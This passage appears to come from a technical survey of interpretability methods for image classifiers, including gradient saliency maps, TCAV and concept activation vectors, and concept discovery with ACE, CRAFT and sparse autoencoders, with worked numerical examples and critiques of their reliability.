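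The top-ranked pixels gave better accuracy than the bottom-ranked ones for a simple network trained on photographs of house numbers, but the reverse was true for standard ResNets on two sets of object photographs when the images kept less than 40% of their pixels. Like ROAR, this test relies on retrained networks, so the result alone is not conclusive.

Shah and colleagues built images in which they knew which part determined the label. One half of each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1 and the other showed a meaningless square pattern, and either half could be on top. The networks were 99.99% accurate, and blanking out the pattern almost never changed a prediction. Yet the gradient maps highlighted both halves. When the digit was always on top, the maps highlighted only the digit.

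Shah and colleagues use the term *feature leakage* for cases where the map for one image also marks places where the evidence appears in other images. They prove that it can occur in a very wide network with one hidden layer. In that network, the gradient has the same size in every position where the signal could appear and is zero elsewhere. This makes sense because a derivative measures what would happen if a pixel changed, and drawing part of a digit over the pattern could well affect the logit. In a set of taxi photos with captions sometimes above and sometimes below the car, a gradient map might highlight both strips even though one is empty.

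Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raise a more basic problem. Adding the same quantity to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if that quantity depends on the image. Suppose the derivatives for one pixel are 2 for the cab logit and −1 for the zebra logit. Adding five times the pixel's value to every logit changes the derivatives to 7 and 4 but leaves the network's predictions the same. The gradient of a single logit therefore does not depend only on how the network classifies images. The derivative of the difference between the two logits is 3 in both cases, which is a good reason to prefer contrastive maps.

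Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that gradient maps of ordinary networks show recognisable objects because each logit also acts as a rough measure of how typical an image is of its class. The gradient would then show which changes make the image more typical, rather than what separates the class from others. To test this, they trained networks to be better or worse at measuring typicality. The better ones had clearer gradient maps, and the worse ones had noisier ones.

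In a deletion test on an ordinary network, gradients from networks that better measured how typical an input is identified unimportant pixels more accurately than the ordinary network's gradients did. We would not expect this result if a gradient map mainly reflected the network that produced it. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients for explanation and recommend that deletion tests measure changes in probability or accuracy instead of logits.

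Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small malicious changes to its input, improves the maps in both respects. Shah and colleagues found that it largely removed the leakage. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas and Bordt (2023) suggest that the resulting maps make sense to people because robust networks respond less to changes that make an image unrealistic than to changes that keep it realistic. Their gradients therefore point mostly towards realistic changes. But adversarial training produces a different network, and its maps do not explain the original one.

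### When the features are concepts

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) points out that scoring concepts is itself a form of attribution. The inputs are the amounts of each concept in a layer, and the function is the rest of the network. If t in the second example above were the amount of "caption" in an image, Integrated Gradients would still give it a score of +2, even though more "caption" would lower the logit. A recognisable concept name makes it more tempting to conclude, wrongly, that more of the concept raises the logit.

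The step from the last layer to the logits is linear, so concepts from that layer fall under the exception for linear models. Fel and colleagues prove that, for these concepts, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input, occlusion and RISE all get the best possible scores on three faithfulness measures. This guarantee doesn't hold for concepts from earlier layers, because the rest of the network is not linear.

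TCAV uses derivatives and has no reference input, so the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not cover it, but it shares the weaknesses of gradients. If an engineer added a large enough multiple of the "caption" amount to every logit, the TCAV score for "caption" would become 1 for every class, without changing any predictions. Using the difference between two logits avoids this problem for concepts as well.

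Suppressors can also distort the concept direction. A CAV usually comes from a linear classifier, which may give weight to activations unrelated to the concept because they cancel noise. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions so they could measure the true "timestamp" direction by comparing the same image with and without one. The classifier's direction separated the two groups of images better than the difference between their average activations did, but it was further from the true direction. The proof of Caraker and colleagues applies to any kind of score, so rankings of correlated concepts are no more reliable than rankings of pixels.

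A practical advantage of concepts is that there are far fewer of them than input features. Testing 10 concepts at 20 strengths each takes 200 runs of the layers above the chosen one, and shows where the logit rises, levels off or falls. Changing one concept at a time can still miss the effects of combinations, such as the harbour and the open sea, and large changes may produce activations that no real image would cause.

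## Testing a concept you can name

If an engineer suspects that a pneumonia classifier relies on a particular concept, such as hospital tags, they can test this using Kim and colleagues' TCAV procedure and a folder of example pictures.

### From example pictures to a score

The analyst works through these steps:

1. Collect pictures that show the concept, and random pictures for contrast.
2. Choose a layer, run all the pictures through the network and record that layer's activations.
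3. Train a linear classifier to tell the concept pictures from the random ones by their activations.
4. Take the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept pictures, and scale it to length 1. This is the CAV, v.
5. For each image of the class, compute the gradient of the class logit with respect to the layer's activations. The image's *sensitivity* to the concept is S = gradient · v, the rate at which the logit changes as the activations move along the CAV.
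6. Divide the number of images with S > 0 by the number of images. This is the TCAV score.
7. Repeat with fresh random pictures, typically 500 times, and test whether the average score differs from 0.5.

Thirty pictures can be enough to test a concept. Kim and colleagues collected thirty for each of several concepts from an image search engine, and found that "arms" mattered more than the others for the class "dumbbell". An earlier visualisation had suggested the same, because a picture generated to activate a neuron for dumbbells showed an arm holding one.

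Step 3 is deceptively easy with a small folder, however. The 17 by 17 grid in Inception v3 has 221,952 activations. With so many activations and so few pictures, a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups perfectly, including two groups of random photographs. Only its accuracy on unseen pictures is informative, so Kim and colleagues used a separate test set. They found that colours were easy to detect in every layer, while objects and people became easier to detect in later ones.

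Another check is to sort other pictures by how closely their activations align with the CAV. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the CEOs in the examples wore suits.

In two widely used image networks, "red" scored high for fire engines, "striped" for zebras and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. "Female" scored high for aprons, although neither network had gender among its classes. Kim and colleagues had a known answer to compare the scores with only in an experiment with captioned photographs. The agreement with common sense is encouraging, but few people will question a score that confirms what they expect.

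### What the count leaves out

Suppose that a layer has two activations, the CAV is (0.6, 0.8), and the class has four images:

| Image | Gradient of the logit | Sensitivity | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 | Yes |
| 2 | (0, −1) | −0.8 | No |
| 3 | (2, −1) | 0.4 | Yes |
| 4 | (−1, 1) | 0.2 | Yes |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The average sensitivity is 0.1, because image 2 nearly cancels the other three. If the gradient for image 2 were (0, −10), the average would drop to −1.7, but the score would still be 0.75. A concept that raises the logit by a trivial amount in every image scores 1, so it ranks above a concept that raises the logit by a large amount in only nine images out of ten.

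Average sensitivities can also mislead, because they depend on how a hidden layer scales its inputs. *Concept Gradient* (Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that computes 0.1x₀ + x₁, where x₁ matters ten times as much as x₀. Suppose a hidden layer stores x₀ divided by 100 and the next layer multiplies it by 100. A step of length 1 along the hidden layer's x₀ axis then changes the output by 10, while the same step along its x₁ axis changes it by 1, so the average sensitivities wrongly rank x₀ above x₁. Rescaling an axis doesn't change the signs of the sensitivities. Bai and colleagues think such extreme scaling is rare in trained networks, so the average is still worth reporting next to the score.

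For any one CAV, the TCAV score in the last layer before the logits is always 0 or 1, because the step to the logits is linear and a logit's gradient is therefore the same for every image. If that gradient is (2, −1), every image in the example has a sensitivity of 0.4 and the score is 1. If it is (−2, 1), the score is 0. For this reason, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues do not compute TCAV scores for layers with no non-linear step after them (*Explaining Explainability*, 2024). Averaging over many runs can hide the problem, because an average of 0.9 in such a layer means that the sensitivity was positive for 90% of the CAVs, not for 90% of the images.

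### Chance and unstable scores

Any set of pictures, even a meaningless one, produces a CAV. To guard against meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues use the repeated runs in step 7 and a t-test, a standard check of whether an average differs from a given value by more than chance would explain. They compare the average score with 0.5 because a random direction should raise the logit about as often as it lowers it. The test removed a high score for "dotted" in one layer's results for zebras. Nicolson and colleagues instead compare the scores with the average for CAVs that separate one random set from another, which is often very close to 0.5 but need not be.

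A concept can pass the significance test without being important. If the scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 over 500 runs is more than four standard errors from 0.5 and passes. All the runs also share the same concept pictures, so even a set of 30 unrelated photographs could pass, because it would pull all the CAVs in a common direction. Repeating the test with a second, independently collected set of concept pictures is a better safeguard than adding more runs with the first.

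The choice of random pictures can also change the score noticeably. In the four-image example, suppose a fresh random set turns the CAV by 16 degrees, to (0.8, 0.6). The sensitivities become 0.8, −0.6, 1.0 and −0.2, and the score falls from 0.75 to 0.5 because image 4's sensitivity has become negative. In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved that the variance of a CAV shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures, and confirmed this on images, text, tables and images combined with text. But in most of their experiments, the variance of the TCAV score hardly fell as N grew. They attribute this to images whose sensitivity is close to zero, where a tiny error in the CAV can reverse the sign. More class images don't necessarily help, because an error in the CAV can shift many of their sensitivities at once.

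Wenkmann and Garreau recommend splitting a fixed supply of random pictures into several modest sets and averaging the scores. In *α-TCAV* (2026), Schnoor, Said and colleagues dispute this because each smaller set gives a noisier CAV, and noise pulls the score towards 0.5. For example, suppose an image's true sensitivity is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 when the CAV uses all the pictures. The measured sensitivity is then positive 84% of the time. With a quarter of the pictures, the standard deviation doubles and the figure drops to 69%. Averaging four such runs makes the score vary less, but it stays around 0.69.

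Schnoor and colleagues use all the pictures for one CAV and replace each yes-or-no vote with a graded one:

vote = Φ(S / τ)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the image's sensitivity due to noise in the CAV, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at zero. If τ is 0.4 for all four images in the example, the score is 0.62 with the original CAV and 0.59 with the turned one, instead of 0.75 and 0.5. A version of the formula tuned to match the average of several runs had about a third less variance in their model. The two recommendations are compatible, since averaging several runs still makes sense when counting signs.

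The graded vote measures confidence in the sign of the effect, not its strength. As the analyst adds pictures, τ shrinks, so even a tiny positive sensitivity eventually counts as a full vote.

### Comparing related concepts

CAVs for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often point in similar directions. To separate them, researchers can train the classifier on one concept against the other instead of against random pictures, which produces a *relative CAV*. To test stripes on zebras, Kim and colleagues used dotted and meshed textures as the contrast.

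The simplest way to compute a CAV is to subtract the average activations of the contrast pictures from those of the concept pictures, without training a classifier. A relative CAV is then the "striped" direction minus the "dotted" direction, and its sensitivity is the difference between their sensitivities. If the striped and dotted sensitivities are 0.5 and 0.4, the relative sensitivity is +0.1. If they are −0.1 and −0.4, it is +0.3, although both textures lower the logit. A high relative score therefore means that stripes raise the logit more than dots do, or lower it less.

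Kim and colleagues also used relative CAVs to examine a network that grades photographs of the retina from 0 to 4 for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Grade 0 means no disease and grade 4 is the most severe. For grade 4, concepts that doctors associate with it scored high and an irrelevant one scored low. For grade 1, the concept HMA, a kind of aneurysm, scored relatively high, although it is more typical of grade 2. The network also often graded grade 1 eyes as grade 2. A doctor who saw the results said she would like to tell the network to give HMA less importance for grade 1.

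The scores pointed the doctor to a plausible source of a known error more directly than any single saliency map could have, but they do not establish the cause. A positive sensitivity for grade 1 means that more HMA raises the grade 1 logit, which on its own would make the network predict grade 1 more often, not less. The error would follow if HMA raised the grade 2 logit even more. Computing the sensitivity of the difference between the two logits would test this.

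### Layers that disagree

The analyst has to choose a layer, and the choice can reverse the conclusion. Nicolson and colleagues tested this on Elements, an artificial dataset of coloured, textured shapes in which they controlled what determined each class. The concept "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in another, although the concept classifiers were more than 93% accurate in every layer tested. In a network trained on ImageNet, "striped" had a positive influence on the classes "tiger" and "leopard" in one late layer but no detectable influence in earlier layers.

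A single ReLU shows why CAVs from two layers are not interchangeable. Suppose that a concept adds 2 to an activation just before the ReLU. In an image where the activation was 3, the ReLU's output rises from 3 to 5. In an image where it was −1, the output rises from 0 to 1. No single step after the ReLU can match both changes. Nicolson and colleagues prove that an exact match between layers requires the function between them to be linear, except for an added term that repeats with the earlier layer's CAV as its period. Such a function is unlikely in a real network.

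Complete contradictions were uncommon. Among significant scores, the layers split evenly between positive and negative influence in 2.1% of cases on ImageNet and 5.5% on Elements. Partial disagreement was more common, with at least a quarter of the layers differing from the rest in 14% and 23% of cases. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers. If the layers disagree, it is better to report a separate score for each, because they may represent different aspects of the concept.

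### CAVs that include other concepts

A CAV is named after its folder of examples, but it can also represent whatever else those pictures have in common. In one version of Elements, only triangles could be red, but triangles could also be other colours. The class "striped triangles" then had a high TCAV score for "red". Nicolson and colleagues call this *entanglement*, and detect it by measuring the cosine similarity between CAVs, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. When "red" and "triangle" always occurred together, their CAVs were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

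Nicolson and colleagues consider the high score for "red" misleading, because the network classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly. That accuracy is not quite conclusive, because every red shape in this dataset was a triangle, so a network that treated red as extra evidence for triangles would also have made no mistakes. The "red" examples used the same combinations of colour and shape, so they would also have shown only red triangles. Adding red squares to these examples would help separate the two concepts, and showing the network a red striped square would test whether it relies on the colour.

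Concepts that exclude one another can be entangled too. The CAV for "red" often pointed partly away from those for "blue" and "green", so moving along it means more red but also less blue and green.

A CAV can also encode position because it has a separate weight for every activation at every place in the grid. If all the examples have stripes on the left, the CAV may represent "stripes on the left". To check for this, Nicolson and colleagues arrange the CAV's weights back into the grid and map their overall size at each position. An even map suggests that the CAV doesn't favor one part of the image. If the weight is concentrated on one side, the rest of the image contributes little to the score.

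An analyst who controls where a concept appears in the example images can test whether its position matters. For the class "striped triangles on the left", CAVs for stripes and triangles on the left scored high, while CAVs for the same concepts on the right often scored no differently from chance. The engineer with the pneumonia classifier could test in the same way whether a tag matters only in the corner where one hospital prints it.

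### A skin cancer classifier

Nicolson and colleagues applied these checks to a network they had trained to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer. They used 12 clinical concepts, such as regular and irregular streaks, and three possible shortcuts: dark corners, dark borders and a ruler in the photograph. They computed each CAV from 70 pictures of its concept and repeated the analysis with 30 random sets.

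The scores looked sensible at first. Irregular features favoured a melanoma diagnosis, many clinical concepts had consistent scores across layers, and the possible shortcuts were often not significant. A doctor might have concluded that the network reasoned much like an expert.

With random contrast pictures, the classifiers for the clinical concepts were only 50% to 65% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. Using pictures that experts had marked as lacking the feature raised the accuracy to between 60% and 75%. But the new CAVs for concepts with opposite meanings were often the most similar. The CAV for "regular vascular structures", for example, had a positive similarity only with the one for "irregular vascular structures". The two concepts had the same contrast pictures, so both CAVs probably pointed away from "no visible vessels" more than towards a particular pattern. Nicolson and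 colleagues concluded that neither set of clinical CAVs could produce meaningful scores.

The concept activation vectors (CAVs) for the shortcuts were 80% to 90% accurate, but the results were inconclusive. "Ruler" counted towards melanoma in one layer and against it in another. Even consistent, significant scores in the expected direction therefore also need checks on the CAVs.

### Whose pictures define the concept

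Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, computed CAVs for 32 concepts in a scene-recognition network, once with pictures from the ADE20k dataset and once with pictures from Pascal. Both sets of CAVs detected their concepts well, but the average cosine similarity between the two CAVs for the same concept was only about 0.08, close to the 0 expected of unrelated directions. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling" and very slightly negative for "rock".

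Part of the difference may come from the linear classifier, which can give weight to activations that only cancel noise, as Pahde and colleagues found. The datasets also differ in content, with dogs appearing in 12% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k images. When Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a simple formula that predicts the network's output from the concepts in each image, "dog" was among the top concepts for cornfields with Pascal but not with ADE20k. They advise using concept pictures that resemble the network's training data.

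The contrast pictures need to be chosen just as carefully. *Concept activation vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that a CAV can depend strongly on this rather arbitrary choice. If an analyst tests "caption" with captioned photos of taxis against random photographs, the CAV will also contain "taxi", and the score for the class "cab" will be high even if the network ignores the caption. Taxi photos without captions are a better contrast.

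Ramaswamy and colleagues also question whether a concept can explain a class if it is harder to recognise than the class. In one of their examples, the explanation of "bathroom" consisted of "toilet", "shower", "countertop", "bathtub" and "screen door", all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom". The network could hardly have identified a bathroom by first identifying objects it recognises less well. The warning is reasonable, but the comparison may favour the classes. The concept classifiers were linear and used features from a network trained on ImageNet, whereas the results for the classes came from a network trained on scenes. Several unreliable detections, such as a possible bathtub and a possible toilet, can also together give a reliable answer.

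Someone who supplies the concept pictures can manipulate the result. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge changed each pixel value in the concept pictures by at most 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. The changes moved the pictures' activations towards those of another concept, or towards the average of unrelated images. After the attack, "corgi" appeared important for the class "honeycomb", and "striped" appeared not to matter for "zebra". Changes designed for one network also worked on two others with different architectures, so an attacker does not need access to the network being tested.

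Brown and Kvinge measured average sensitivities instead of counting signs and found that random noise in the concept pictures also shifted the results. Poor image quality could therefore distort a score even without an attacker. An auditor should collect the concept pictures independently and check whether a second set leads to the same conclusion.

### Better directions

Subtracting averages is often a better way to compute a CAV than training a classifier. It came closer to the true direction in Pahde and colleagues' timestamp experiment, and Elisha and colleagues chose it for *ConEx* because it is more robust to small disturbances. Wenkmann and Garreau found that it gave the most stable CAVs for a given amount of computation, and they cite a measurement in which it was about 46 times faster on average. It does not solve the problems of unrepresentative pictures or concepts that always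 occur together.

Some concepts have no single direction. Suppose a layer places tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can separate each animal from the other three, so the network can classify all four. But no straight line can separate the striped animals from the plain ones, because each pair sits at opposite corners of a square.

*Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) replaces the straight boundary with a curved one around the parts of activation space where concept examples cluster, which may be several separate areas. Its score, TCAR, is the share of a class's images that fall inside these areas. TCAR correlated better than TCAV with the share of images in which people had marked the concept. The correlation was 0.86 for TCAR and 0.52 for TCAV on bird photographs, and 1.00 and 0.60 on handwritten digits.

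This comparison does not show that TCAR explains the network better. TCAR never uses the logit, so it measures whether the network's activations reveal a concept, not whether the concept affects the output. Crabbé and van der Schaar criticize TCAV for giving "yellow wings" a high score for American crows, which are black. But a network's output for crows could be sensitive to yellow wings even if no crow in its training data had them, and TCAV is meant to detect that sensitivity.

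The same caution applies to their medical example, a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer. Classifiers could read a standard five-level cancer grade from its activations with 90% to 100% accuracy, although the grade was not among its inputs. But the grade depends only on two scores that were among the inputs, so classifiers could recover it from any layer that preserves those scores. The high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the network had learned the grading system.

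*Concept gradients*, the method of Bai and colleagues, handle curved concepts and still measure the effect on the output. The analyst trains a second network, g, to predict how strongly the concept is present, usually by adapting a copy of the original. At each image, the gradient of g serves as a local CAV:

concept gradient = (∇g · ∇f) / (∇g · ∇g)

Here ∇f is the gradient of the class logit and ∇g is the gradient of the concept prediction, both with respect to the same layer. The result estimates how much the logit changes per unit of the concept. Suppose a layer has one activation, a, the amount of the concept is a², and the logit is 3a². The logit then rises by 3 for each unit of the concept. With a CAV of +1, the sensitivity is 6 at a = 1 and −6 at a = −1, so the TCAV score for two such images is 0.5, which suggests that the concept has no effect. The concept gradient is (2 × 6)/(2 ×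 2) = 3 at a = 1 and (−2 × −6)/(−2 × −2) = 3 at a = −1. If g is linear, the concept gradient has the same sign as the CAV's sensitivity, so using it doesn't change the TCAV score.

Bai and colleagues tested concept gradients on a small network where they knew each concept's true effect. The method's mean squared error was 0.0036, against 0.035 for the best CAV. They also ranked 112 bird attributes by importance for each photograph and counted how many of the bird's labelled attributes appeared in the top 30. With Inception v3, the figure was 98% for concept gradients and 73% for TCAV. The bird result is weaker evidence, because a method can score well by naming what is in the picture, even if the network doesn't use it. If a network ignored eye colour, for example, a faithful method would lose marks for ranking it low.

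The analyst must also decide whether to hold the other concepts fixed when one changes. Bai and colleagues consider an output of x₀ + x₁ with two overlapping concepts, c₀ = x₀ and c₁ = x₀ + 0.1x₁. Taken one at a time, the concepts have gradients of about 1.0 and 1.1, so both seem to raise the output. Taken together, they have gradients of −9 and +10, because the output equals 10c₁ − 9c₀. Raising c₀ while holding c₁ fixed requires a large fall in x₁, which lowers the output. Both results are correct, but only the second measures the effect of each concept with the other held fixed. On the bird photographs, scoring all the attributes together found only 31% of the labelled ones, so Bai and colleagues recommend scoring each concept separately. A concept's score then includes the effect of whatever usually changes along with it.

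## Finding concepts nobody has named and locating them

Ghorbani and colleagues used ACE, which takes its concepts from the images of a class instead of from a list, and found that the most important concept for Inception v3's "basketball" class was the players' jerseys. They then looked at 50 training photographs of basketball and saw a jersey in 48 of them. TCAV could have scored "jersey" too, but only if an analyst had thought to test it, and an analyst would probably have collected pictures of balls, hoops and courts.

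Concept discovery removes the need for a list of concepts chosen in advance, but the analyst still has to decide how to split the activations, how many concepts to look for and what to call them.

### One activation, several concepts

In *A Holistic Approach*, Fel and colleagues treat concept discovery as a form of *dictionary learning*. A dictionary learning method collects the activations of many images, or pieces of images, and looks for a set of directions (the dictionary) that can rebuild them:

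activation ≈ amount₁ × concept₁ + amount₂ × concept₂ + …

Take a layer with three activations and two concepts, (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3). An image that contains one unit of each has the activation

(2, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 3) = (2, 2, 3)

If the output weights are (1, 0, −1), the logit is 2 − 3 = −1. Removing the second concept leaves (2, 1, 0) and raises the logit to 2. The first concept therefore adds 2 to the logit, and the second subtracts 3.

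A discovery method starts with activations such as (2, 2, 3) and has to find both the concepts and the amount of each. Many combinations would fit, so each method restricts which ones it accepts. The table extends a comparison from *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025).

| Method | Amounts | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ACE (clustering) | One concept per piece of image | The centre of each cluster |
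| Principal component analysis | Positive or negative | Perpendicular directions |
| CRAFT (non-negative matrix factorisation) | Zero or positive | Directions with no negative entries |
| Multi-dimensional concept discovery | Positive or negative | Groups of directions |
| Sparse autoencoder | Zero for most concepts | Any directions, often thousands |

Even if clustering found the same two concepts, it would have to assign (2, 2, 3) to just one of them. The second is closer, so the explanation would leave out the first, and the rebuilt logit would be −3 instead of −1.

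### Clustering pieces of images

ACE takes 50 images of a class and cuts each one up three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, so the pieces range from textures to whole objects. It resizes every segment to fit the network's input, fills the gaps with grey and records the activations in a late layer. The k-means algorithm then sorts the segments into 25 clusters, and TCAV scores each cluster as a concept.

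Before scoring, ACE keeps only the 40 segments nearest the centre of each cluster and drops clusters that are small or come from only a few images. This leaves at most 1,000 of the 7,250 segments. The filtering makes the concepts look coherent, but a hospital tag that appears on a handful of X-rays would probably be discarded, even if it determined the network's predictions for those X-rays.

The surviving concepts can still be informative. For police vans, the tyres and the police logo mattered, but the asphalt did not. For carousels, the lights mattered more than the seats.

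In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues object that the grey filling can distort the activations. They also point out that a segment can belong to only one cluster, so a segment showing both a jersey and the crowd behind it counts as one or the other.

### Factorising crops

CRAFT uses square crops instead of segments. Many networks train on crops, so these need no grey filling and look familiar to the network. CRAFT takes the crops from images that the network assigns to the class, averages each crop's activations over all positions, and stacks the results as the rows of a table, A. Non-negative matrix factorisation then looks for two smaller tables whose product is as close as possible to A:

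A ≈ U × W, with no negative numbers in U or W

Each row of W is the direction of one concept and serves as that concept's CAV. Each row of U gives the amount of each concept in one crop. For a new image, CRAFT keeps W fixed and finds the non-negative amounts that best rebuild the image's activations.

Because no values are negative, concepts can only add to one another, which tends to produce recognisable parts. For "chain saw", CRAFT found what look like the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. The same restriction limits CRAFT to layers without negative activations, such as those that follow a ReLU.

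The factorisation is generally not unique, which matters most for concepts that tend to occur together. Suppose that in every image, the amount of each of the example's two concepts is at least half the amount of the other. The directions (4, 3, 3) and (2, 3, 6) then rebuild every activation just as well, and (2, 2, 3) is the sum of a third of each. These new concepts contribute +⅓ and −1⅓ to the logit, instead of +2 and −3. Both pairs of contributions add up to −1, and the activations alone do not determine which explanation is right.

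Concepts can also merge in the last layers, where the activations of images from the same class become more alike because the network only has to tell the classes apart. A concept from these layers may therefore consist of crops with nothing obvious in common. To split such a concept, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the largest amounts of it, records their activations in an earlier layer and factorises those. The analyst can apply the same step recursively to the resulting sub-concepts. Different concepts can thus come from different layers, but someone still has to decide which ones to split.

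### Importance from varied amounts

CRAFT ranks concepts without TCAV scores, because gradients are noisy and become noisier further from the output. It multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, runs the rest of the network and records the logit. After many repetitions, it computes each concept's *total Sobol index*:

index = average variance when only this concept's multiplier varies / variance when all the multipliers vary

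The average covers many random settings of the other multipliers. In the worked example, the logit is 2m₁ − 3m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the multipliers. The multipliers have equal variance, so the two concepts contribute to the logit's variance in the ratio 4 to 9. Their indices are 4/13 ≈ 0.31 and 9/13 ≈ 0.69.

The second concept gets the higher score even though it counts against the class. A Sobol index measures the size of an effect but not its direction, so the user should also check whether removing the concept raises or lowers the logit. The multipliers never exceed 1, so the index also does not measure what would happen if an image contained more of the concept.

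The index accounts for combinations. If the output were m₁ × m₂, so that both concepts had to be present, each would have an index of 4/7, or 0.57. These add up to more than 1 because each includes the concepts' joint effect. Sobol indices can also detect concepts that substitute for each other, such as the harbour and the open sea, because varying one while the other is weak changes the output. In tests, removing the concepts ranked highest by Sobol index lowered the logit faster than removing those ranked highest by TCAV.

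### Concepts with several directions

The activations for a wheel may vary with its size and the angle of the photograph, so one direction may not be enough to represent it. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery* (MCD) represents a concept as a *subspace*, such as a plane. It groups activations that lie close to the same subspace and uses principal component analysis to find the main directions in each group. A leftover subspace contains anything the concepts don't cover.

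Suppose that the only concept is the plane of the first two activations. MCD then splits the earlier activation into

(2, 2, 3) = (2, 2, 0) + (0, 0, 3)

With the same output weights, the concept contributes 2 to the logit and the leftover contributes −3. The leftover has the larger effect, so the analyst can see that the concept explains only part of the decision. ACE doesn't show how much the segments it discards affect the decision.

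MCD treats each position in the layer's grid as a separate piece of the image, so its concepts appear as blocky regions that people find hard to tell apart. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) introduces a successor, HU-MCD, which finds objects and parts with the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose segmentation network. To avoid filling the area outside each segment with grey, HU-MCD passes the segment's mask through the network together with the image, and the layers ignore activations that come only from outside the mask. The first layer still receives a narrow band around the segment, because the shape of a small part such as a tyre could otherwise be lost.

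One of HU-MCD's concepts for the class "tailed frog" was human hands, presumably because people often hold the frogs they photograph. The method can show hands in any layer, but it can measure their importance only where all later steps are linear, usually the last layer before the logits.

### Sparse autoencoders

ACE and CRAFT usually explain one class at a time with a few dozen concepts at most. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can learn thousands of concepts from all classes together, so that cars and buses can share a "wheel" concept. It has two parts. The encoder computes the amounts z from an activation x, and the decoder multiplies each amount by its concept's direction and adds up the results to give a rebuilt activation x̂. Training adjusts both parts to make this quantity small:

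|x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of the amounts)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second encourages the SAE to use few concepts, but it also makes the amounts too small. If an activation contains 3 units of a single concept with a direction of length 1, and λ = 1, the total is lowest at z = 2.5 instead of 3. A *TopK* SAE avoids this by dropping the second term and keeping only the k largest amounts. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) keeps 8, 16 or 32 amounts at each image position, from a dictionary of 8,192 or 16,384 concepts.

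SAEs are easier to scale up than standard clustering and factorisation software because they train on small batches, like any other network. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues trained SAEs on all 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. With 2,000 concepts for the vision model DINOv2, a TopK SAE reproduced about 90% of the variation in the activations, compared with 67% for Semi-NMF, a relative of CRAFT's factorisation that accepts negative activations.

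The concepts include some that few people would have listed. Among 16,000 concepts from DINOv2, one responded to the shadows of dogs, one to the edges of petals, and one to barbers but not to their clients.

### Stability between runs

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can return different concepts if their weights start from different random values. Fel and colleagues measure this by finding the best one-to-one match between the directions from two runs and averaging the cosine similarities of the matched pairs. Identical sets of directions score 1. On DINOv2, Semi-NMF scored 0.93, but the TopK SAE scored only 0.54. In one comparison, the second most important concept for "rabbit" had no close match in the other run; the nearest direction had a similarity of 0.58.

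Fel and colleagues interpret a score near 0.5 as a sign that roughly half the concepts return and the rest are new. The same average could also arise if every concept returned badly distorted, so the matches are worth checking one by one.

Their solution, the *archetypal SAE*, requires each direction to be a weighted average of real activations or, in practice, of 32,000 cluster centres. A relaxed version that allows small departures from these averages scored 0.93 for stability and reproduced almost as much of the variation as the TopK SAE.

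Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, show that this stability comes mostly from the starting point. Both archetypal runs begin with the same cluster centres as their directions, so their dictionaries are identical before training starts. Brzozowski and Chung gave an ordinary SAE the same starting point and compared two runs of each kind on DINOv2 activations for photographs of rabbits:

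| SAE | Distance between runs (0 = identical) | Share of variation reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 57% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 54% |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 57% |

The runs were less alike with the archetypal restriction than with a shared start alone. On a small language model, archetypal SAEs with independent random starts also converged more slowly than ordinary SAEs. The experiments cover only one image class, one language model and one set of training choices, so the restriction might help elsewhere. But agreement between runs with the same start is no evidence that the data determine the concepts.

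Cosine similarity can also make dictionaries look more alike than they are. The directions (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98 because they share a large first entry. If that entry is the average activation, subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are opposites. In the rabbit experiment, subtracting the average activation reduced the cluster centres' average similarity from 0.30 to about 0.

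Archetypal SAEs may also be better at matching single concepts to objects. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects each and trained SAEs with as many concepts as there were kinds of object. They then tested how accurately the amount of a single concept predicted whether an object was present. On DINOv2, the accuracy was 95% for the archetypal SAE and 81% for the TopK SAE. An accuracy of 81% is poor because, with 20 equally common objects, always answering "absent" would score 80%. Brzozowski and Chung did not repeat this test, so it is unclear how much of this advantage also comes from the starting point.

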